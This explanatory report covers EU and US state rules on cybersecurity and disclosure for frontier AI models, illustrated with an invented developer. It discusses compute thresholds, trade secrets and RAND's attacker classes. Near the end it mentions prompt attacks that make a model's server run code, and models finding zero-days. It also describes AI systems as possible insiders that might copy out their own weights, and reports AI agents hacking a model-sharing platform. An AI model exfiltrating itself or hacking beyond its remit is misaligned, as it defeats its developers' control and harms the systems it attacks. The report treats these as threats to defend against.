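# Cybersecurity Controls and Disclosure Requirements for High-Capability AI Models

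## What is protected, and who asks to see it

A developer of a high-capability AI model works under two recent sets of rules. Cybersecurity rules require it to stop outsiders and its own staff from copying or tampering with the model and the systems that produce it. Disclosure rules require it to tell regulators, auditors, customers and the public how it built the model, what data it used and how it manages the risks. Much of the difficulty of complying arises because both sets often apply to the same files.

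The main European Union law is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, *Article 53*). For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, Article 55 also requires developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Developers can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary text with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, to show that they comply (European Commission, 2025). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how the Commission may inspect a model and how it runs proceedings that can end in a fine (European Commission, 2026).

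In the United States, the comparable laws are state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is very similar in scope and substance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, repeats most of California's requirements and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

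### The assets, in one example

Larkfield is an invented company with 900 employees and yearly revenue of $2 billion. Its newest model, Heron, took 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, enough to bring the company and the model under all of these laws. Customers pay to send text to Larkfield's servers over the internet and receive answers. Sixty of them are businesses that build their own products on Heron. The table lists what Larkfield has to protect and how long each item would take to copy over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second.

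| Asset | What Larkfield holds | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One trillion numbers, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | About 4½ hours |
| Architecture | A configuration file and a short design note | Under 1 megabyte | An instant |
| Fine-tuning data | 600,000 sample conversations with staff ratings | 3 gigabytes | 24 seconds |
| Training code | 200,000 lines | About 8 megabytes | An instant |
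| Algorithmic insight | A rule for filtering web text that cuts the computing needed for training by a third | Two sentences | One conversation |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. California and Illinois define a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Weights are the most obvious thing to steal because they contain the result of everything Larkfield spent on data, computing and research. According to RAND (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation on securing weights, the only other things a thief needs are computing power to run the model and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. Larkfield's monitoring runs on its own servers, so it does not cover a stolen copy. The copy would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the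 thief can remove that training with some fine-tuning. Larkfield cannot get a stolen copy back. RAND cited the earlier leak of a language model from Meta in 2023 and, as a more debatable case, one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both models were near the frontier at the time.

A model's architecture consists of its components, their sizes and how they connect. Someone who already has the weights needs the architecture to use them, and a competitor can learn from it which design worked. The architecture is much harder to confine than the weights because an engineer can memorize it and many people need it for their work, including the researchers who look for improvements and the engineers who make the model run faster.

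Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model to shape its behaviour or skills, using chosen examples or reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for better outputs). A rival could fine-tune its own model on Larkfield's 600,000 conversations to give it some of Heron's skills without paying anyone to write or rate conversations. The conversations would also show an attacker which requests Larkfield taught Heron to refuse and how they were worded, which would help the attacker find wording that Heron doesn't refuse. A thief could use the training code to save engineering work, and could learn the techniques it implements by reading it carefully.

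Those techniques are the least tangible asset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The definition covers ideas used before and during training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data; ideas for improving a model after training, such as a new fine-tuning method; and ideas for running it faster or getting better answers from it. It excludes weights, raw datasets and whatever the field already knows. The categories overlap in practice. Larkfield's filtering rule exists as code, as a page in an internal document and as something its inventors know, so a thief could get it by hacking a laptop, taking the document or persuading a researcher to talk.

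A stolen insight helps the thief build each new model, but it doesn't give the thief a model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's comparisons of a model's answers steer its training. A rival that had stolen the method before its publication could have made every language model it trained from then on more usable. The rival would still have needed computing power, data and capable engineers, and a thief who lacks them may have to sell the idea to someone who has them.

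The same report cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, Larkfield's rule, which saves a third of the computing, is worth a little under five months of the whole field's progress. The rule is two sentences long, and its value doesn't make it any easier to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and they note that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call.

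*Recital 115* of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles, mentions securing algorithms, servers and data sets as well as model weights. It lists accidental leaks and unauthorised releases as risks, along with theft.

### Four audiences for disclosure

Regulators want to check that a developer complies with the law and to investigate when something goes wrong. In the EU, the regulators are the national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They can ask Larkfield for documentation of how it trained and tested Heron and what its evaluations found. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Regulators also want evidence to help them write the next round of rules. *Trust but Verify*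 (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes gathering such evidence as a main purpose of the California law, since AI changes too quickly for legislators to know in advance what to require.

Independent auditors and evaluators examine the developer's claims directly. An auditor compares what Larkfield did with what the law and Larkfield's published policies required. Under the Illinois law, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. To judge this, the auditor needs unredacted copies of documents that everyone else sees redacted. An evaluator tests the model itself, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf.

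The AI Act entitles business customers who build on a model to information that gives them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations and lets them meet their own legal duties. A firm that turns Heron into an assistant for hospital records needs to know how the model handles medical text and where it fails, but it doesn't need Larkfield's rule for filtering web pages.

The public receives the least detail, and its members have very different interests. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 107*, the EU's training summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights. A novelist, for example, might read Larkfield's summary to find out whether Heron was trained on a collection that contains her books. The summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the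 official template, the level of detail varies with the source of the data to protect trade secrets. The American state laws, which are aimed at different readers, require developers to publish their risk policies and summaries of their risk assessments. California's legislature gave accountability and public trust among its reasons.

In the peer-reviewed legal article *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) find a common principle in the EU's arrangement: sensitive information goes to narrow audiences under a duty of confidence, and information the public needs for accountability goes to everyone.

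### What makes something a trade secret

Larkfield will regard much of this information as a trade secret. The legal definition of that term contains a security requirement.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, protects information as a trade secret only if it meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that the wording follows the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organisation's treaty on the subject.

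The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) treats nearly every form of business, scientific and technical information as a trade secret, provided that the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Suppose Larkfield keeps its fine-tuning conversations in a folder that all 900 employees and a few contractors can open, without access logs or confidentiality agreements. A competitor obtains the folder and Larkfield sues. Although the conversations were valuable and nobody outside knew them, Larkfield may well lose because it did so little to keep them secret. It would have a much better case if it had restricted the folder to forty named people and logged each access, even if the competitor had still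 got in. In a similar case in October 2016, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the Austrian Supreme Court accepted usernames, passwords and a limited circle of identified people as adequate protection, despite a security breach.

The law requires reasonable protection and tolerates some failures, but even good protection is not enough once a secret becomes common knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, treats actual secrecy and reasonable measures as separate elements. Once a thief has posted the filtering rule online and it has become widely known in the field, the rule is no longer secret and cannot be made secret again, however careful Larkfield was. Larkfield could still pursue the thief.

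Both legal systems also let competitors discover the same thing independently or reverse engineer it, although in the EU a contract can prohibit reverse engineering. The EU directive also excludes from protection the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. When a company's secret is only two sentences long, it may be hard to distinguish from a researcher's experience.

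### How disclosure and secrecy conflict

On paper, Larkfield can give its documents to an authority and keep its trade secret. EU law treats legally required disclosure as lawful, and the authority remains bound to confidentiality. Each copy is a security risk, however, because it sits on a computer that Larkfield does not run. If the AI Office, one auditor and sixty business customers each hold some version of Heron's documentation, a thief has sixty-two more places to try and will choose the weakest. When inspecting a model, the Commission may also demand access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may involve outside experts.

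*Article 78* of the EU AI Act allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it. The Illinois General Assembly lets a developer make its auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These terms limit the number of files in circulation, but they do much less to protect information a reader can remember, which can include a short algorithmic insight.

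California and Illinois require large developers to publish descriptions of how they secure unreleased model weights. These descriptions could help attackers, so both states allow redactions to protect cybersecurity as well as trade secrets.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the security and the training were sound. Larkfield might state that only forty people can reach Heron's weights and that it screened the fine-tuning data for tampering. A customer who sees only Heron's answers can't confirm either statement. Larkfield could call its access lists confidential to hide that the true number is four hundred, but it could make the same claim if its defences were excellent. California's legislature found that voluntary reporting had left gaps of this sort, and that not all developers were providing information consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public. Ziosi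 and colleagues accept that companies hold much of the technical expertise and should design their own safeguards, provided government bodies can verify what the companies claim.

Commentators disagree about whether a regulator can insist on seeing the evidence. Margoni and King read the AI Act to mean that confidentiality limits what an authority may pass on but does not cancel the developer's duty to disclose. They warn that without independent review of secrecy claims, the system could become "self-certified opacity". A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) thinks the balance already favours the companies, because officials must show that a request is strictly necessary, while a company can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality.

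## Deciding which models and developers are covered

Heron was an easy case because its 3 × 10^26 operations and Larkfield's revenue are well above every threshold in these laws. Many models are harder to classify. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of the American states' computing threshold, and only the states consider the developer's revenue.

An operation here is one addition or multiplication that a chip performs during training. Legislators count operations because more computing has usually produced a more capable model, and because a developer can estimate the count before it has a finished model to test.

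| Law | Which models | Which developers | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate others | Anyone who places the model on the EU market | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | All, but most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Above 10^26 operations | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
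| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | Above 10^26 operations | As in California | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

### The European presumption

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 51 of the AI Act as amended in July 2026. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold of 10^25 training operations creates only a presumption of high-impact capabilities. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives a 2024 estimate of tens of millions of euros for the cost of a training run of that size.

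A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. Companies reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance, so the deadline can pass before training ends. Along with the notice, the developer can argue that the model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

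The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It considers criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including the model's test results, its access to tools and its number of users. Under that annex, a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, so a very popular model could be designated even if it was inexpensive to train.

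The rules apply to developers anywhere in the world who place a model on the EU market (amended text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Building a systemic-risk model into one's own product counts as placing it on the market. Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't normally have to write documentation for regulators and business customers, but they do if the model has systemic risk. The Act mostly doesn't regulate research before release, but the duties to notify the Commission and to assess risks can begin during development.

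These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. Developers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules and impose fines since 2 August 2026.

The 2026 amendments changed very little of this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly gives companies more time to prepare for the separate rules on high-risk AI systems. As the law firm Steptoe (2026) points out, it doesn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. In the chapter on those models, it replaces only one paragraph, on codes of practice. The new paragraph removes the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission must instead publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Developers can still rely on the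 Code of Practice.

### The American line and where it came from

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies working on the largest models to tell the federal government what they were training, who held the weights, how they protected the weights physically and digitally, and how the models had performed in adversarial tests. It provisionally defined the largest models as those trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

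By then California's legislators had already used the number in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) used it again, with the order's wording, and New York and Illinois followed. None of the three states kept the lower threshold for biology. Their laws apply only to models trained on a broad data set, so a model trained only on genomes is exempt regardless of its size.

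All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained a model of Heron's size but earned $80 million last year would meet only the computing test. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, such a developer must publish a high-level transparency report that lists details such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions.

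The statute also requires the start-up to report critical safety incidents and forbids it from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk. The start-up doesn't have to publish a safety framework, the document in which a large developer explains how it secures unreleased weights. All three states allow civil penalties for breaking these rules only against large frontier developers.

New York's original RAISE Act used a different test, which combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote the act to match California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements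 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and New York's accredited universities when they do academic research. In all three states a developer can give a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation without triggering a transparency report, because the laws don't count that as deployment.

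California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and is the only one of the three in force in December 2026. Illinois has the most complicated schedule. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a disclosure statement on file naming its owners and contacts. The requirements for a safety framework and a yearly audit follow a year later.

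The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit. One sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as also delaying transparency reports and incident reports until 2028. A careful developer would be ready to report incidents in Illinois from January 2027.

### Counting the operations

Suppose Larkfield also trains a smaller language model, Wren, with 2 × 10^11 parameters (weights) on 2 × 10^13 tokens (word fragments). The usual estimate of training compute, in operations, is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the weights.

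6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

Wren is well above the European threshold and at about a quarter of the American one. Larkfield has to notify the Commission, but California doesn't require it to publish a transparency report on Wren.

Larkfield then uses another 8 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning to make Wren a better programmer. The Illinois, California and New York definitions all count the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original training run. The total is now 1.04 × 10^26, which makes Wren a frontier model in all three states. Larkfield was already a large frontier developer because of Heron, so its framework and transparency reports must now cover Wren too.

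The total is only 4 percent above the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. If the true figure for reinforcement learning were 5 percent lower, the total would be exactly 10^26 and the laws would not apply. Operations are also harder to count in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts at a task, which the training procedure then scores, and generating a token takes about two operations per weight, compared with six in ordinary training. The state laws don't specify whether to count attempts that the developer discards, so an engineer could leave them out in good faith and arrive at a total below the threshold.

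Larkfield should therefore write down how it counts training compute before a model gets close to a threshold, and keep the logs. For the EU, it should count broadly, because recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used before release for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

### When another company does the fine-tuning

Many businesses fine-tune models that they did not build. The European Commission initially said it was difficult to determine when such a business becomes the provider of a new model, and left the question to later guidance. Under a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines, a business becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the business can't find out or estimate how much computing was used to train it, the threshold is a third of 10^25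 floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A new provider can meet its documentation duties by adding information about its changes to the existing documents.

A Larkfield customer that fine-tunes Heron would have to use more than 10^26 operations to exceed this threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning jobs are thousands of times smaller.

If a separate company had bought Wren's weights after the first training run and done the reinforcement learning itself, it would be the provider of a new model in the EU. A third of 2.4 × 10^25 is 8 × 10^24, and the buyer would have used ten times that much compute.

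The result is less clear in the United States. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used". Larkfield used 2.4 × 10^25 operations and the buyer used 8 × 10^25. Their combined total exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company exceeds it alone, so on this reading there is a frontier model but no frontier developer to report on it. A regulator could reply that the definition of a frontier model adds later modifications to the original run, and that the buyer should be responsible for the total. That argument is easier to make in Illinois, where the definition of a developer omits the words about what the person has used.

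### Where the count and the capability part ways

California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems", but its threshold now misses some of them. "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counted operations as the statutes do, including those used for reinforcement learning, the models below the threshold are not frontier models under state law, and California requires no transparency report for them. A single larger model would keep Anthropic a frontier developer, but the main duties apply to models above the threshold. The smaller models may still exceed the EU's threshold.

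Anthropic attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, although it still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithmic progress steadily weakens any fixed computing threshold. The historical estimate given earlier is that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with 10^25 in about 27 months.

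In the EU, the more likely problem is that the threshold will include too many models. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them far behind the frontier. Developers of those models would have to carry out the same risk assessments and apply the same security measures as the leading companies.

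The count also leaves out most of what happens after training. The Commission accepts that a model below its threshold may pose systemic risk because of its reach or its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

### The exemption for models weaker than a free download

The Code of Practice's security commitment requires signatories to protect a model against the attackers they have identified, but it doesn't apply if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The argument for this exemption is that a thief who wants a dangerous model gains little by stealing one less capable than a model they could download for free.

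The exemption could apply within months of a model's release. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) compared downloadable models with the best publicly available closed ones, using benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. With a three-month lag, a downloadable model would match early September's leading closed model by early December. The security commitment would lapse once a downloadable model overtook the closed one. A developer could therefore spend a year building defences that the Code requires for only a few months after release.

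Larkfield would be unwise to plan on that. A downloadable model might beat Heron on an average of many benchmarks and still be worse at finding software flaws. Larkfield would then have to defend its choice of comparison. Raschka's figures also exclude unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

The exemption does not remove Larkfield's other reasons to protect the weights. Article 55 of the AI Act still requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, and the state laws on unreleased weights do not depend on how a model compares with downloadable ones. Relaxing its defences would also make it harder for Larkfield to show a court that it had taken reasonable steps to protect its trade secrets.

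### The case for counting, and the alternatives

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law will apply, how simple the determination is and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of operations does well on timing and simplicity but less well on verification by outsiders. Anthropic reported that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. An auditor with access to the developer's records could still check the count against logs of chip use.

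A thief can copy a model's weights during training, so a developer needs to know that it must protect them before anyone can test the finished model. A threshold based only on capability would apply too late to protect the weights during training.

Testing capability is still a better way to find out which models are dangerous, and the EU's legal definition is already based on it. Choosing the tests and getting honest results are both difficult. A model's score depends on the tools it has and on how hard the testers try, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to try very hard.

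A cost threshold such as New York's original $100 million is easy to understand, but it would miss more models as chips and algorithms improve. Revenue is easier for outsiders to check and shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of what the company's model can do.

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter proposed that the Commission raise the threshold, explore measures of capability, and give developers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption. They also wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the rules only against risks specific to frontier models.

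The European design seems better than the state laws' because it combines an early warning based on computing with a power to designate capable models trained with less. The state laws have no such power. That power is useful only if the Commission exercises it, and designating models one at a time may be slow. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure, but the Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, which either can extend by another three.

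California's department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In SB 53's findings, the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

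## Choosing which attackers to defend against

Once Larkfield knows that the laws cover Heron and Wren, it has to decide which attackers to defend against. Good passwords and a locked server room might stop an amateur, but not a foreign intelligence agency. The AI Act requires "adequate" protection but doesn't specify which of these attackers to plan for, and defending against an intelligence agency costs far more.

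The usual vocabulary for this decision comes from the RAND report cited earlier, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024). It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level to match each class.

| Attackers | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
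| Opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state agencies, standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

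An operation's class depends on the effort behind it rather than who runs it. A skilled hacker who attacks thousands of companies at random counts as an amateur. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred $10 million operations a year, while even the most capable states reserve the largest operations for a handful of targets.

SL3 groups insiders with crime syndicates. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but already has access, and defending against either takes about the same investment. The defences overlap only partly, so a company can be strong against hackers but weak against its own staff and still describe itself as close to SL3.

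The definitions are also worded more cautiously at the top of the scale. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations.

Larkfield can't dismiss the $10 million attacker, because stealing Heron for that amount would cost far less than training a model like it. The European Commission puts the cost of training with 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. A model like Heron, with thirty times as many operations, would cost at least €300 million to train.

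### The routes to the weights

Nevo and colleagues also listed 38 routes an attacker might use to get closer to the weights. They kept a route if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The table gives one example from each of the nine groups of routes, with its feasibility for each class of attacker from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

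| Group (number of routes) | Example | Amateur | Professional | Syndicate or insider | State, standard | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a flaw unknown to the software's maker (a zero-day) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Using a backdoor built into a security product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
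| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Sending the model a prompt that makes its server run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Access to data or networks (3) | Wiretapping | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Tampering with outside code that the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
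| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Each score is a rough likelihood that one operation by the most capable attackers in the class could complete that step against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Completing a step brings the attackers closer to the weights but doesn't necessarily deliver them. To arrive at the scores, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The researchers asked the experts for estimates, showed them the provisional results and then held workshops to discuss those results.

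If an attack route scores above 1 for a class of attacker, the security level matching that class needs a defence against it. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals but 4 for syndicates, so defences against it first become necessary at SL3. At least nine routes, including armed break-ins and planting a spy as a job candidate, score 1 for every class of attacker except states.

All of this rests on expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The published scores are rough averages, although the researchers threw out opinions that known cases contradicted. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about states and exotic methods such as reading secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions. Many of the national security experts said that most of the top state operations they knew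 of had never become public, so the scores for states may well be too low.

A score also applies to only a single attempt. Suppose states make ten independent attempts against Larkfield over several years, each with a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

The scores for weaker attackers are probably out of date too. In 2024 the experts thought it barely feasible for an amateur to find and use a zero-day. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that, given suitable tools and access, can discover zero-days in many well-defended systems and work out how to use them without a human directing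 each step. OpenAI restricts what customers can do with Astra, but an attacker with a comparable model that lacked those safeguards might be able to carry out, for $10,000, attacks that used to require a syndicate. A developer choosing which attackers to defend against today should score the routes again instead of copying the 2024 table.

RAND's classes also leave out the model itself. Thiergart argues that developers should treat a capable AI system as a new type of insider, which might copy out its own weights or interfere with the data centre. This became less hypothetical in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Larkfield could include Heron among its possible attackers, although RAND's measures of staff and budget don't fit a model well.

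### What the rules require

Under Measure 6.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must write down a Security Goal specifying the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must also take account of the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. The developer must then explain to the AI Office, in the Model Report, how its defences meet the goal. The Code names RAND's report as one piece of guidance the developer can compare its defences against.

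The Code doesn't prescribe a security level. Since syndicates and insiders both belong to RAND's third class, a developer that takes the wording seriously will end up close to SL3. It must also plan for states only if it "expects" them. Larkfield would have trouble arguing that no state would want Heron, given the arithmetic above.

The American state laws give developers more discretion. California requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. Larkfield could meet this requirement by truthfully describing SL1 practices. Its lawyers also have a reason to keep the description vague, because California can penalise a developer for departing from its published framework.

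California's statute doesn't define "unreleased", which matters for a model like Heron. Customers use Heron through Larkfield's online service, but nobody outside the company has received the weights. If "unreleased" describes the model, Larkfield's duty ended on launch day, but if it describes the weights, the duty continues for as long as Larkfield keeps them to itself.

The broader reading is more convincing. The statute has a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others, and the legislature didn't use it here. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident also includes theft of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury, whether or not customers were already using the model. And the narrower reading would remove the duty just when Larkfield copies the weights onto many more servers to handle customers' requests. Larkfield could still argue for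 the narrower reading on the grounds that people routinely say a company has "released" a model when it opens an online service, and that courts may hesitate to impose penalties under an ambiguous rule.

The EU Code avoids the problem because its security commitment lasts until the developer makes the weights publicly downloadable or securely deletes them. Larkfield should write the same rule into its American framework and specify whether it applies to copies on a cloud company's machines or a customer's own servers, since those copies are off Larkfield's premises but not public.

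### What the leading developers have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links security to what a model can do. In an earlier version, Anthropic required its "ASL-3" security standard for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard covered attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically and by roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

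Anthropic excluded these attackers on the grounds that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for biological weapons, because a state with its own weapons programme learns little from a model that helps undergraduates. The argument is much weaker for a model that finds software flaws or speeds up AI research, which a state might badly want. A state could also pass the weights on, or lose them to someone else.

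Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, then widened the exclusions to cover both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand a senior member of the research team, so ASL-3 and SL3 were not equivalent despite the matching numbers.

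In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, presenting version 3.0 as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind less careful rivals.

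The new policy is stricter on insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that ASL-3 protections still apply to all of Anthropic's models and that security must now cover insider threats. Anthropic recommends SL4 and protection against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, for the whole industry, but this doesn't commit Anthropic to reach SL4 alone. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of the company's risk reports.

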